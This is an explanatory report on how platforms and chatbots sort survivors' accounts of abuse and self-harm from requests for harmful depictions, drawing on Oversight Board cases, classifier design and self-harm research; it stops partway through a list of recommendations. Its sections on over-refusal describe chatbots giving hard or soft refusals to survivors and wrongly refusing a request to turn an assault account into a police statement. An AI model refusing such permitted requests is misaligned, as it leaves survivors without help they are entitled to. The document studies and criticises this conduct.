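# Telling survivors' accounts of abuse and self-harm apart from requests for harmful depictions

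## Survivors' accounts, requests for depictions, and the systems that sort them

Social media platforms remove posts that promote or sexualise abuse, violence or self-harm, and the companies that run chatbots train them to decline requests for such material. People who have lived through abuse or self-harm use the same services to talk about what happened to them. This matters most where people distrust formal reporting systems, according to *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment* (2026), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Survivors use many of the same words as people who post or request harmful material, and filters and chatbots often treat the two groups alike.

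An *account*, or disclosure, is a person's description of abuse, violence or self-harm they experienced. It becomes *testimony* when the person gives it publicly or for a legal purpose. A *request for a harmful depiction*, or elicitation, is a message in which someone asks a system to produce sexualised, glorifying or instructional material about abuse, violence or self-harm.

Four examples will recur throughout:

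- (a) A woman writes on a social network that her former partner checked her phone every night, called her worthless and told her that nobody would believe her.
- (b) A survivor pastes her own account of an assault into a chatbot and asks it to turn the text into a police statement.
- (c) A user asks a chatbot to invent a graphic scene of sexual violence.
- (d) A user tells a chatbot about weeks of suicidal thoughts and ends by asking about a method.

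The ex-partner post (a) is a plain account. The police statement (b) is an account with a request, and a chatbot that declined every request to write about sexual assault would decline it. People want this kind of help. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) describes a pilot chatbot that collects details from people whose intimate pictures were shared without consent, then writes a formal report for the authorities, leaving a blank for the person's name.

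The invented scene (c) contains no account. Whether it breaks the rules depends on the service, since novelists ask for violent scenes too. An early-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, allowed models to write erotica and gore in appropriate contexts. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, explains that the spec also required models to comply when a user asks them to transform sensitive text that the user supplied, which covers the police statement. The question about a method (d) is harder to classify because it is both an account and a request for instructional material.

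### Why the words overlap

People who report an assault and people who ask for a scene of one both have to name it. Accounts of verbal abuse overlap even more with such requests, because the writer often repeats what the abuser said. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020), a survey of research on automatic detection, counts any language that could offend, demean or marginalise another person as abusive. The ex-partner post contains such language, although the words are the ex-partner's. The survey also cites Black activists who reported that Facebook deleted posts about their own experiences of racism.

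Researchers who label texts by hand noticed the difference years ago, but they have not agreed on where to file it. The clearest record comes from work on sexism, which is a milder subject than assault, so the parallel is loose. *FHSTP@EXIST 2025 Benchmark* (2025) works with a scheme that sorts messages by the author's intention:

- direct, where the message is itself sexist;
- reported, where someone shares a sexist situation that a woman suffered;
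- judgmental, where the author describes such a situation in order to condemn it.

*Divided by discipline* (2024), a literature review, describes a 2020 scheme that counts "reported assertions" as a type of sexist tweet. The example given is a teacher's remark about a pupil who could not believe he had lost a race to a girl. *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), which labels social media videos, instead counts reported sexism as *non-sexist* content. One of its examples is a woman's account that opens with "He began to isolate me".

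Similar texts can therefore get opposite top-level labels, depending on who designed the scheme. A program trained only on the 2020 scheme's top-level labels would learn to flag the ex-partner post.

### Where a platform can stop a post

Platform reviewers judge existing posts rather than requests to write something, so the harmful counterpart of a survivor's account is a post that sexualises, mocks or promotes the abuse. Meta's rule on secretly taken images, for example, forbids sharing them with the intent to mock, sexualise or identify the person shown.

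The crudest filter is a word list. Matlach and Castillo (2025), in *Off-limits*, a briefing from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, searched TikTok for "rape" in English, German, French and Hungarian, setting their connection to the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Hungary in turn. On a desktop computer, TikTok blocked the English word in the United Kingdom and Germany and offered links to support for survivors, but allowed the same search in France and Hungary. It blocked the German word in all four countries and showed only a notice about community guidelines. It allowed the French and Hungarian words in all four.

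Search blocking also varied with spelling. On one phone account, TikTok blocked "r@pe" but allowed "rape", "rap3" and "r@p3". This was a small manual test of one term, and it concerned searches, so the block keeps people from finding accounts. But it shows a word list blocking too much and too little at the same time. Users also avoid such lists by substituting other words or symbols. English speakers write "grape", and some French users replace the word for rape or abuse with a purple emoji. Both survivors and people posting the material the list is meant to catch can use these substitutions.

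A *safety classifier* is a program that reads a text and labels it as allowed or harmful. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers traditionally build one by collecting thousands of examples, labeling each as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and training the program on the labels. The program never receives the policy, so it has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. If most texts with explicit words in them are labeled unsafe, the words themselves become good evidence of harm. A 2021 error analysis cited in *Divided by discipline* is consistent with this. Many of the features that misled the classifier were individual words, either explicitly sexual or strongly negative, and both kinds are common in accounts of abuse.

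Newer systems take a written policy as input and reason about whether a text breaks it. This should help with survivors' accounts, since a policy can make an exception for them in one sentence. But OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform its policy-reading models, which are slower and cost more to run.

Platforms are moving in this direction anyway. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that one new system for catching adult sexual solicitation found more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. By mid-2026 language models had taken over half of Meta's human review requests, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Financial Times. In Meta's internal tests, the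 models made 13% fewer errors on average. Some employees complain that the models block or hide harmless posts and that the company lacks good measures of their performance, which Meta disputes. None of these figures is specific to survivors' accounts, and solicitation is probably easier to identify, because people describing how they were solicited rarely write as if they were advertising.

The remaining route is user reports and human review, which do not reliably keep legitimate posts up. One of the two cases in the Oversight Board's ruling concerned a video of a woman on a bus in India confronting a man who was trying to grope her. A news organisation posted it in November 2025 with a caption about women's safety. Because a third party posted it, the video is strictly awareness-raising rather than an account, but accounts go through the same process. A user reported the video the same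 day. Human reviewers assessed it three times, policy specialists agreed with them that it broke the rules, and Meta removed it and penalised the page. The page's appeal failed. Meta restored the video, with an age limit and a warning screen, only after the Oversight Board took up the case.

The specialists could have kept the post up under Meta's *awareness-raising exception*, which allows otherwise prohibited material when someone shares it to inform or condemn. In this case, the exception required that the survivor not be identifiable, that there be no nudity, and that the post avoid a "sensational context", a phrase Meta has not defined for users or its own reviewers.

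A platform can also leave a post up but make it harder to find. When Meta puts a "Mark as Sensitive" screen on a post, its systems automatically stop recommending the post to other users. In *Sexual Violence Awareness-Raising Posts Should Not Be Buried*, Board member Dad objects that this reduces the reach of survivors and advocates who have broken no rule.

### Where a chatbot can stop a message

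A message to a chatbot usually includes a request, which the system has to judge as well as any story the message tells. In the police statement, the story is about an assault and the request is for a rewrite. Someone who judges the request separately from the story can classify the message easily, but a filter that gives the whole message a single label may well mislabel it.

The message can trigger a safety measure before the model starts answering, while it is answering, or after it finishes. OpenAI describes this sequence in its 2026 documentation for ChatGPT's image generator. Classifiers check the request first, and the service refuses it at that stage if it breaks policy. A separate monitoring model then checks the generator's inputs and outputs. OpenAI's text systems have similar layers around a model also trained to respond safely. For self-harm, a small, fast classifier flags anything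 that might be on the subject, and a slower model that reasons from the written policy reviews what was flagged. OpenAI tunes the fast classifier for high recall, so it misses little but also flags many innocent messages. It would flag both the account and the question in example (d), as well as a message from someone describing self-harm that ended years ago.

A system can flag a message without refusing it. Anthropic's December 2025 post on user wellbeing describes a classifier that detects possible suicidal thoughts and fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. In either case, a banner appears with helplines and other sources of human support. A person in crisis and a person writing a short story therefore get the same response. This does the writer little harm because it only adds a banner, but the same classifier would be a bad basis for blocking messages.

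Human reviewers see a conversation, if at all, only after the user has received an answer or a refusal. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post mostly about threats of violence, explains that trained staff assess flagged conversations in context because automated systems can detect a signal of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance.

A *refusal* is a language model's decision not to engage with a message, and *over-refusal* is refusing what it should answer. People disagree about where refusal starts. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, defines it as any failure to engage in the way the context calls for. This includes both "hard" refusals, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", and "soft" ones, where the model steers the conversation to another topic. One participant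 had come to prefer hard refusals because she could at least tell when they were happening. The definition affects any count of how often chatbots turn survivors away, because a polite redirection that this study counts as a refusal might pass as a good answer in a company's own tests.

### Two kinds of error

A *wrongful restriction* (a false positive) happens when a system removes, hides or refuses an account that the rules allow. A *missed request* (a false negative) happens when a system lets through a request or post that breaks the rules.

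| | The system lets it through | The system removes, hides or refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Account that the rules allow** | Correct | Wrongful restriction |
| **Request or post that breaks the rules** | Missed request | Correct |

Most classifiers produce a score, and the service chooses the threshold at which it acts. Lowering the threshold catches more requests for harmful depictions but also stops more survivors' accounts, and raising it does the reverse. Only a better classifier can reduce both errors at once.

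The ratio of accounts to requests also matters. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 messages mention sexual violence, and 950 are survivors' accounts while 50 are forbidden requests. A classifier that gets 4% of each kind wrong will stop 38 accounts and miss 2 requests. A company could truthfully call this classifier 96% accurate, even though nearly all of its errors would block survivors.

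Developers now tend to report the two errors separately. In tests on single messages about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic found that its late-2025 models responded appropriately to about 99% of clearly risky requests and refused at most 0.075% of benign ones. But the benign requests were on topics like suicide prevention research, so the low refusal rate is weak evidence of how the models respond to people describing their own lives. Anthropic put indirect expressions of distress in a separate, ambiguous group.

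The errors can also change independently of each other. In its 2026 system card for the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal but some regressions in how the model handled conversations about suicide and self-harm. Changes to the model's standing instructions largely fixed these regressions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and Astra improved on its predecessors in both. OpenAI built its benchmark from cases that earlier models got wrong, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

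The message that asks about a method fits no single row of the table, because its account belongs in the top row and its question in the bottom one. A system that must attach one label to the message will get part of it wrong, but a model that writes its own reply can respond to the suicidal thoughts and withhold the method.

### Five views of what the decision should rest on

The simplest view is that services should restrict graphic detail no matter who writes it, because a true description can hurt a reader or serve as instructions just as an invented one can. Others would keep general rules against such material but explicitly exempt survivors and the people who speak up for them. A third group wants systems to distinguish using harmful language from mentioning it, so that repeating an abuser's insult to report it does not count as insulting someone. A fourth would label the writer's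 intent separately from the content, so that harmful material in a message does not by itself mark its author as someone seeking harm. The last view is that services should judge the system's reply instead of sorting writers. OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5 under the name safe completion, in which the model gives the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits.

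## The case for restricting graphic detail whoever writes it

This view starts with the reader. If a graphic description does damage, the writer's history does not undo it.

Reviewers also have no good way to check that history. Anyone can type "this happened to me", so anyone who writes in the first person can use an exception for survivors. On public platforms, some people have a reason to abuse it. In the bus-harassment cases, experts told the Oversight Board that shocking posts tend to attract engagement, which creators can turn into income, and that ranking systems can rarely distinguish concern from curiosity. The Board was also worried about engagement bait presented as awareness-raising.

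A rule about detail should also be easier to apply consistently, because reviewers can see detail on the page but have to infer purpose. The reviewers who took down the Indian bus video got it wrong several times in a row, even though they had an exception for awareness-raising. Meta's rule for content that endangers children doesn't depend on purpose. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta removes such content regardless of the context or the person's motivation for sharing it.

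### The Swedish case

The best-documented dispute over such a rule is the Oversight Board's case *Swedish journalist reporting sexual violence against minors*. The person described in the title as a journalist ran a campaigning Facebook page about child sexual abusers and Sweden's penalties for sex crimes, and was writing about other people's experiences.

In August 2019 the author posted a stock photo of a girl with her head in her hands. The caption described the rapes of two unnamed minors, giving their ages, the municipality where the first crime took place and the perpetrators' sentences. One perpetrator, a minor himself at the time, had avoided custody. The author argued that Swedish justice was too lenient, called for a register of sex offenders, and put court reference numbers and links to local news coverage in the comments. The post received about two million views.

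The post stayed up for two years. A user reported it for bullying in September 2019, and an automated review found no violation. In August 2021 Meta sent it to human reviewers based on a classifier score and the number of views over a two-week period. The reviewers decided that it broke the rule on child sexual exploitation, and Meta removed it and barred the author from posting for 30 days. When the author appealed, Meta kept the post down but cancelled the strike against the account because it accepted that the purpose was to raise awareness.

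So Meta had already accepted the author's purpose. It removed the post because one line described the physical aftermath of the first rape in detail and another quoted the perpetrator's sexually explicit remarks to his friends about the girl.

Meta argued in its defence that depictions of rape can re-traumatise victims, invade their privacy and make it easier to harass them. It cited the American anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN, British and EU strategies on child sexual abuse, and several academic articles. Meta acknowledged that some of its other policies make exceptions for awareness-raising. But it told the Board that, for depictions of rape, it could not determine where the risk of re-traumatisation begins and the benefit of awareness ends, so it banned graphic depictions even when people share them in good faith. The ban included descriptions in words. People could still report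 on rape if they left out the graphic detail.

This is a reasonable argument for a bright line. If nobody can tell where the boundary is, a company that cares most about the victims will err well on the side of caution and accept losing some worthwhile posts. The Board conceded part of the premise, noting that some survivors may be less willing to speak out if they fear that graphic details of the attack will go viral.

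It overturned the removal anyway. In its view, a precise, clinical description of the aftermath did not sexualise a child. It thought the quotation didn't either, because the sexualising language was the perpetrator's and the author repeated it to inform the public about a crime. The author had taken the wording from Swedish news reports of court testimony.

The Board also pointed out that Meta banned "depiction" and allowed "reporting" without explaining the difference to users or in its internal guidance for reviewers. It asked Meta to define graphic depiction and sexualisation, and to explain how graphic content differs from legal, clinical and medical terms and how reporting on child sexual exploitation differs from the exploitation itself. Meta restored the post after the Board ruled against it, and promised definitions by the end of 2022 in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding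 a Post Describing Sexual Violence*. But it said it would still not allow graphic written descriptions, even in reporting.

The case weakens the claim that detail is easy to judge consistently. Meta found the two lines graphic, while the Board found the description clinical. In 2021 Meta removed five posts from this page under the same policy, then restored three of them because it had removed them by mistake. Better definitions would probably help, but deciding whether a description is graphic would still take judgement.

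### Identifying the victim

Meta also worried that the Swedish post could identify the girl. It named nobody, but a neighbour might work out who she was from an age, a place, the sentence imposed and a court reference number. The Board calls this functional or "jigsaw" identification. Meta's rule at the time covered identification only by name or image. The Board could not tell whether this post raised the risk, and some members thought that Meta should protect the child whenever there is doubt.

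Identification is a separate problem from graphic detail, because a post can expose a child without explicit language and a clinical description of an injury may identify no one. The argument is strongest when somebody else tells the story, as here, because the person who bears the risk did not choose to publish. An adult who writes about her own assault under her own name has made that choice, although she may also expose relatives. Meta's *Child Sexual Exploitation, Abuse and Nudity* now allows the company to remove content that is likely to identify a victim by means other than name or image.

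Later cases suggest that the Board divides more over whether children can be identified than over how vivid the depiction is. In the Oversight Board's *Videos of Teachers Hitting Children* (2025), Meta defended a ban on all photos and videos of real non-sexual child abuse, whatever the sharer's intent, with a few narrow exceptions. Meta permits written descriptions. This rule is much easier to apply than one about graphic language, since a reviewer only has to check for a photo or video. A majority of the Board still wanted an exception for posts that condemn or report abuse and do not make the child identifiable. The minority would have removed both videos, because online content is permanent and contextual clues can identify a child even when the face is blurred. In the Oversight Board's *News Documentary on Child Abuse in Pakistan* (2024), the majority gave most weight to the passage of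 time, which had reduced the possible direct harm to the children.

Meta did not penalise either poster in the teacher cases, again because both had meant to raise awareness. In practice, the company considers the material when deciding whether to remove a post, and the author's purpose when deciding whether to punish them. This softens the rule considerably for the author, but the post is still removed.

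### Does reading about self-harm raise the risk?

Graphic depictions of self-harm raise concerns about imitation as well as distress. Axios' *Facebook tightens rules around self-harm images* (2019) reports that Facebook tightened its limits on graphic depictions of cutting in September of that year. Meta's *Working with experts around the world to support our global community* states that the ban on graphic cutting images applies even when someone is seeking support or speaking about their own experiences. X's *Suicide and Self-harm policy* allows personal disclosures but asks people to avoid detailed information about methods.

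The best recent longitudinal evidence comes from Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and Banyard (2026), in *Trajectories of Persistent Exposure to Self-Harm–Encouraging Websites and Subsequent Mental Health Outcomes*. They surveyed 2,197 Americans aged 13 to 22 twice, about a year apart, and asked whether they had visited or seen websites that encouraged suicide, self-injury or extreme dieting. Of these, 18.5% reported such sites both times. The researchers then looked only at people who had not reported each problem in the first survey, and adjusted for demographics and earlier mental health:

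| Outcome a year later | No exposure | Exposure in both surveys | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-injury | 10.2% | 25.7% | 3.14 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 21.3% | 33.4% | 1.88 |
| Disordered eating | 5.3% | 11.7% | 2.46 |

These differences are large, but the design cannot show that the websites caused them. Young people who are already struggling may look for such sites. Consistent with this, those who had first seen one by accident were much less likely to report exposure again a year later. Exposure to sites that encouraged suicide also did not significantly predict suicidal thoughts.

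More importantly for survivors, respondents answered a question about sites they perceived as encouraging self-harm, and the survey did not distinguish sites that promote it from sites that discuss it. The study therefore gives more support to a rule against encouraging self-harm than to a rule against describing it in detail.

Surveys that ask people about imitation give more direct evidence. *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* surveyed about 5,300 people, over 5,000 of whom had a history of self-harm. Roughly three-quarters of those with a history said that seeing self-harm content had led them to harm themselves more severely, and a similar share said they had copied what they saw or done something very similar. These figures therefore describe an unusually vulnerable group.

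A national survey in Australia, *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?*, found a much lower figure. Of the respondents who had self-harmed, 16.9% said they had done so as a result of content they had seen, and the odds were about four times higher for young people than for adults. Of the 91 people who attributed their self-harm to content, 63 had harmed themselves in the same or a similar manner to what they saw. Both surveys rely on people's own explanations of why they hurt themselves, which could be wrong. But if people do copy a particular manner of self-harm, someone must have shown or described it to them, which is the most direct support for a rule about detail.

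Effects on mood are less clear. In Australia, 63.3% of those who had seen such content said it worsened their mood, and 3.2% said it improved their mood. In the larger survey, 34.9% reported a worse mood, and more than half said the effect depended on how they felt at the time.

Research has linked media stories about suicide to both harm and benefit, and the details of the story seem to matter. *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* cites a meta-analysis in which reports of celebrity suicides were associated with a 13% rise in suicides over the following one to two months. Researchers call this the Werther effect. The opposite, the Papageno effect, is a fall in suicidal thoughts after people read or watch stories about someone who came through a crisis. *Experiences of suicide survivors of sharing their stories about suicidality* links increases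 in suicide to sensationalised coverage that dwells on the method. Personal stories of hope and recovery show clearer benefits than other prevention messages, and vulnerable people benefit most.

This supports a narrow version of the view, which would remove the method but leave the rest of the story up, and counts against any broader version that restricts people for describing a suicidal crisis at all.

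The recovery stories that researchers test are carefully chosen, though. Braun, Till and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*, randomly assigned 299 adolescents to watch either an unrelated video or one about a boy who masters his suicidal thoughts by getting help. Someone who posts in the middle of a bad month and has not yet recovered is telling a different kind of story. None of these studies compares detailed and sparse versions of such an account, which is the comparison needed to support the view.

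### Grading the detail

A rule about detail can allow for responses between leaving a post up and deleting it. In *Harmful Suicide Content Detection*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) worked with medical professionals in South Korea to sort posts into five levels, each with its own response. They considered how a post might affect its readers, whereas earlier research had mostly tried to predict whether its writer was at risk.

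| Category | Examples | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal | Encouraging or assisting suicide; specific methods | Report to the police and the website |
| Harmful | Photos or detailed descriptions of self-harm; requests for methods | Report to the website for removal |
| Potentially harmful | Personal experiences without specifics; memorial pages; ways to hide scars | A moderator decides whether to report |
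| Harmless | Stories of recovery; sources of help; neutral information | None |
| Non-suicide | Unrelated posts | None |

In the design, a human moderator checks anything the model puts in the first three categories. A survivor's story of recovery counts as harmless, a plain account of past self-harm as potentially harmful, and a detailed description of the act as harmful.

Meta's *Suicide, Self-Injury, and Eating Disorders* sets out similar graded restrictions. Meta removes graphic self-injury content "regardless of context", shows healed scars only to adults and behind a warning screen, and shows written admissions of self-harm only to adults while offering the writer sources of support.

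The Korean examples show how broadly the principle applies. One person wrote on Twitter about wanting to escape from self-harm and attached a photo of a bandaged, apparently bloodstained wrist. The medical experts labeled the post harmful because, under their guidelines, visible blood outweighs a helpful message. Another user listed ways they might end their own life, without recommending them to anyone. The experts labeled that post illegal, for which the prescribed response is a report to the police. Park and colleagues wanted to protect readers, and the label makes sense by that standard, but the writer may well be the person in most danger.

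Two medical experts independently labeled each post using this scheme, and their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is good for material this difficult, but it required expert annotators, repeated rewriting of the guidelines and 25 subcategories. Although the scheme is built on effects, it still relies partly on intent, since one subcategory covers posts where "the speaker's intention is unclear".

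Language models were better at identifying harmful or illegal posts when the researchers' instructions described every category and subcategory. GPT-3.5's F1 score, which penalises both missed harmful posts and false alarms and has a maximum of 100, rose from 38 to 59. GPT-4 reached 77. These models are long out of date, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

When the researchers gave a version of GPT-4 the images themselves, its score on the *potentially harmful* category, where plain personal accounts belong, fell from 54 to 43. This was partly because it labeled borderline posts as harmful. In another test, a model labeled a post as harmful even though the post urged young people not to hurt themselves, apparently because the attached cartoon showed scars.

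No direct follow-up seems to have tested the five levels on a working platform. Related work has used simpler labels. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) has models classify videos as harmful or not harmful under categories based on TikTok's guidelines, and anything that "shows, promotes, or provides instructions for" self-harm can count as harmful. It has the models judge each video alone, without its description, which is one place where a person might explain that they are describing their own recovery.

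*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) treats explicit wording, harmful orientation and actionable detail as separate criteria so that researchers can test each one. One of its datasets consists of real chatbot conversations in which both harmful aims and actionable details may be implicit, so a reviewer cannot always identify the detail from explicit wording alone.

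### What the view has to concede

A rule about detail easily handles the invented scene of sexual violence (c). It also works for the user who, after weeks of suicidal thoughts, asks about a method (d), because the system should not supply the method to anyone. The rule works less well for the two survivors.

A rule limited to explicit sex and physical injury would allow the ex-partner post (a). But one of Meta's two objections to the Swedish post was that it quoted the perpetrator. A rule that treats an abuser's language as harmful detail, no matter who repeats it, would also restrict the word "worthless" in post (a) and the warning that nobody would believe its writer. If she removes those and the nightly phone checks, she is left with something like "my ex was abusive", which is far less useful to a reader trying to work out whether the same thing is happening to her.

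The rule works worse for the police statement (b), because the statement's purpose is to record the detail. An officer needs to know what happened, in what order and with what injuries, and a chatbot that softened or omitted this would damage the survivor's case. The reasons for the rule also mostly don't apply here. The draft has no public audience to re-traumatise, and it is supposed to identify the people involved. The survivor also wrote the graphic part herself, so putting it in order would not expose her to anything new.

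A defender of the rule could answer that it should apply only to public posts, or that survivors need an exemption, which Meta's rules on adult sexual exploitation already include in some cases. Either change would allow the police statement. But the system would then have to take into account who is writing or where the text is going, and much of the appeal of a rule about detail was that it avoided those questions.

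## The case for general rules with exceptions for survivors

People who want an exemption for survivors agree that a platform should remove graphic descriptions of sexual assault by default, because they distress readers and some people post them to mock or titillate. But the ban exists largely to protect survivors, so it makes little sense to enforce it against them or the people who speak up for them.

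An exemption also gives the author grounds for appeal. In the Swedish case, Meta agreed that the author meant to raise awareness, but its rule on children had no exception that could have allowed the post.

### What Meta exempts

Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* is an example of such a rule. Meta removes threats of sexual violence, admissions by perpetrators, posts that mock survivors and almost all images of non-consensual sexual touching. It also removes written and spoken descriptions of such touching, "unless shared by or in support of the survivor".

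Meta puts a sensitivity screen over an exempt description when it goes beyond naming the act. The policy's wording on screens is slightly broader than the exemption, since it also mentions third parties who share a description to condemn the act or raise general awareness. Reviewers judge the sharer's purpose from the caption and context.

The awareness-raising exception for images and video is narrower. Meta may leave them up for adults only, behind a warning label, if the purpose is to raise awareness without a "sensational context", nobody can identify the survivor and there is no nudity.

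Only Meta's specialist teams can apply this exception. Ordinary reviewers have to pass the post up to them, a step known as *escalation*.

If the survivor who wants a police statement (b) posted her account on Facebook instead, Meta's rule would allow it, including the description of injuries, behind a warning screen. The invented scene of sexual violence (c) has no survivor, so the exemption wouldn't cover it. The ex-partner post (a) describes no sexual touching, so this rule doesn't apply to it.

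Meta's published rule doesn't require writers to prove that they are survivors. Requiring proof would exclude many real survivors. Experts told the Oversight Board that low confidence in the police and courts may lead to underreporting in India, and someone who never went to the police has no report to show. The drawback is that anyone can claim the exemption. People who lie about being survivors on a public page at least risk being read by someone who knows them, but that risk is absent in a private conversation with a chatbot.

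The exemption also has gaps. Meta lists descriptions of forced stripping among the statements it removes, but that entry doesn't repeat the exemption for survivors. A woman who writes that a group of men stripped her would have to rely on the general statement at the top of the policy that survivors may share their experiences. The omission may be a drafting mistake, but a reviewer going through the list would have grounds to remove her post.

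### How the exception for images came about

In March 2022, an Instagram account offering news from the perspective of Dalits, who face severe discrimination under India's caste system, posted a video of a group of men sexually assaulting a woman. She was fully clothed and her face wasn't visible. The caption called her a "tribal woman", meaning she belonged to one of India's indigenous peoples.

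According to the Oversight Board's *India sexual harassment video* (2022), a user then reported the video for sexual solicitation, and human reviewers removed it. Meta gave the account two strikes, one of them severe, and barred it from live video for 30 days. The same day, a Meta employee saw a post about the removal through their personal Instagram account and escalated the case.

Meta's specialists restored the video behind a warning screen and cancelled the strikes. The rules had no exception for awareness-raising at the time, so they used a "newsworthiness allowance", a general power to leave up rule-breaking content that is in the public interest. Meta used that power only 68 times worldwide, across all its policies, in the year to 1 June 2022.

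The Board agreed with the outcome but objected to a process that had depended on what one employee happened to see. It asked Meta to write a specific exception into the rule, with roughly the three conditions above. A minority would have removed the video because people who knew the area or had followed local news coverage might recognise the woman. The majority replied that local awareness of an incident doesn't by itself make the victim identifiable.

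The Board reserved the exception for specialists so that decisions would be consistent and someone would weigh the possible harm to the victim. But it had also found that posts did not reliably reach those specialists, so it asked Meta to tell ordinary reviewers when to escalate. These reviewers would still remove a video of an assault, but would escalate it if the exception might apply. Meta added the exception in May 2023.

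### Counting the posts that stayed up

Meta's *Allowing More Social Discourse on Sexual Harassment* (2025) reports that, from 1 December 2024 to 28 February 2025, the company identified over 15,000 pieces of content that raised awareness of sexual harassment or abuse within the rule's criteria. Of this content, 76% was on Facebook and the rest was on Instagram.

This comes to roughly 170 posts a day. The figure isn't directly comparable with the 68 allowances in a year, because Meta combined images and videos covered by the 2023 exception with written accounts covered by its older rule, and doesn't give separate totals. Meta would previously have removed some of the 15,000 posts, but these could be most of the total or a small fraction of it.

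Meta also counted only the posts it judged correctly. It doesn't say how many survivors' accounts it removed even though they met the criteria, or how many posts reviewers considered. Its result would be much less impressive if it had wrongly restricted 15,000 posts than if it had wrongly restricted 500. Meta also doesn't report how many people saw the posts it counted, which matters because it limits the audience for many of them.

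### Two videos from buses

The Oversight Board's decision of 19 August 2026 shows that an account can meet every condition and still be removed. The Indian bus video met them all but, by Dad's count, failed four rounds of human review, the last by Meta's policy specialists.

So escalation worked this time, but the specialists made the wrong decision. Meta told the Board that an internal reviewer with regional expertise had decided that the post didn't meet the exception's contextual criteria. Meta's account doesn't specify which one. The undefined phrase "sensational context" is a likely cause, and the Board thinks it invites wrongful removals. The page had over 1.1 million followers, but the Board says the video had only "more than 60" views before it was removed.

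The Brazilian video is an 18-second clip that a self-described journalist posted to Instagram in December 2025. It shows a man on a bus holding his clothed genitals while he looks at his phone. The woman in the next seat filmed him. The text gave the bus route and the stop where he got off, and the clip had more than 150,000 views. One user reported it for prostitution and another for nudity. After two rounds of human review, Meta had removed the clip as a "creepshot" (a secretly taken sexualised image), given the account a strike and rejected the appeal.

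The awareness-raising exception did not apply because it covers only non-consensual touching, and the man had touched only himself. Meta's internal guidance was also stricter than its public rule. The public rule prohibits creepshots shared with intent to mock, sexualise or identify the person shown. Under the internal guidance, footage of public masturbation breaks the rule if it mocks, sexualises or identifies the person, even when the person sharing it condemns the act.

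Suppose a passenger films a man masturbating beside her and shows his face to warn others. Meta's public policy allows survivors to share their experiences, but under the internal guidance Meta would remove her video and could penalise her account. The Board was right to call this confusing, though its own reasoning isn't entirely clear either. It said the internal guidance made removal the only possible outcome for the Brazilian clip, but it also found no attempt in the clip to show the man's identifying features.

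After the Oversight Board took up the cases in May 2026, Meta restored the Brazilian clip on the same terms as the Indian one. It relied on its nudity policy, which allows adults to see sexual activity when only the outline of the body is visible through clothing. The policy does not provide for a warning screen in such cases, and Meta conceded that adding one was "outside the letter of the policy".

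Other exceptions have failed in much the same way. The Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* describes two posts about eating disorders, one of them by a user who said they had shared a personal story without graphic images. Meta rejected both users' appeals, then restored the posts once the Board selected the cases. The Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* concerns footage of people who had apparently died in a crackdown on protests. Meta removed two videos even though its rule on graphic violence allows posts that raise awareness, and reversed its decisions after the Board contacted it. These cases show that reviewers can fail to recognise the posts an exception was written for, even when the exception has existed for years. They don't show how often Meta's exceptions fail, because the Board chooses its cases.

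One remedy would be to let users explain in an appeal why an exception applies, as the Oversight Board (2025) wanted in its decision on the eating-disorder posts. This seems easy to implement and useful, since the person who wrote a post often knows things about it that a reviewer can't see. Meta's response, *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts Bundle*, commits the company to the narrower step of sharing the measures it takes against excessive removals during awareness campaigns.

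### Warning screens and lost reach

The Board considers warning screens a fair compromise. They let readers decide whether to look, and the attached age limit protects children. In 2022 the majority added that a screen protects the dignity of the woman in the video and keeps other victims of harassment from coming across it unexpectedly. The minority thought a screen was too weak when the victim might be identifiable.

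The dispute is over Meta's practice of automatically ceasing to recommend posts that it puts behind a "Mark as Sensitive" screen. When Meta removes a post, it tells the user why and offers an appeal. As Dad points out, users can't appeal against the loss of recommendation, and it isn't clear that Meta tells them about it. A survivor could win her appeal against removal and still not know why so few people read her post.

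Meta also puts a sensitivity screen on detailed written accounts. If the screen triggers the same automatic restriction, survivors reach fewer people because they described what happened to them, even though the rule explicitly exempts them.

The Board objects that awareness-raising posts need an audience, including lawmakers. It links Brazil's 2018 criminalisation of public sexual harassment partly to hashtag campaigns. It also criticised the automatic restriction in earlier cases about a hospital in Gaza, hostages taken from Israel and the assassination of a mayoral candidate in Mexico.

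Meta has a reasonable case, however. Recommending a post means showing it to people who didn't ask for it, and the Board accepts that ranking systems can rarely distinguish concern from curiosity. A system that promotes whatever holds attention might show a video of an assault to viewers who would enjoy it, and a warning screen wouldn't deter them. This is a better argument against recommending videos than against recommending written accounts. In either case, Meta could tell users about the restriction and let them appeal without recommending everything.

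The Board made four recommendations:

1. Extend the awareness-raising exception from non-consensual touching to other forms of sexual violence.
2. Add a similar exception to the policy on adult nudity and sexual activity, with the same age limits and screens.
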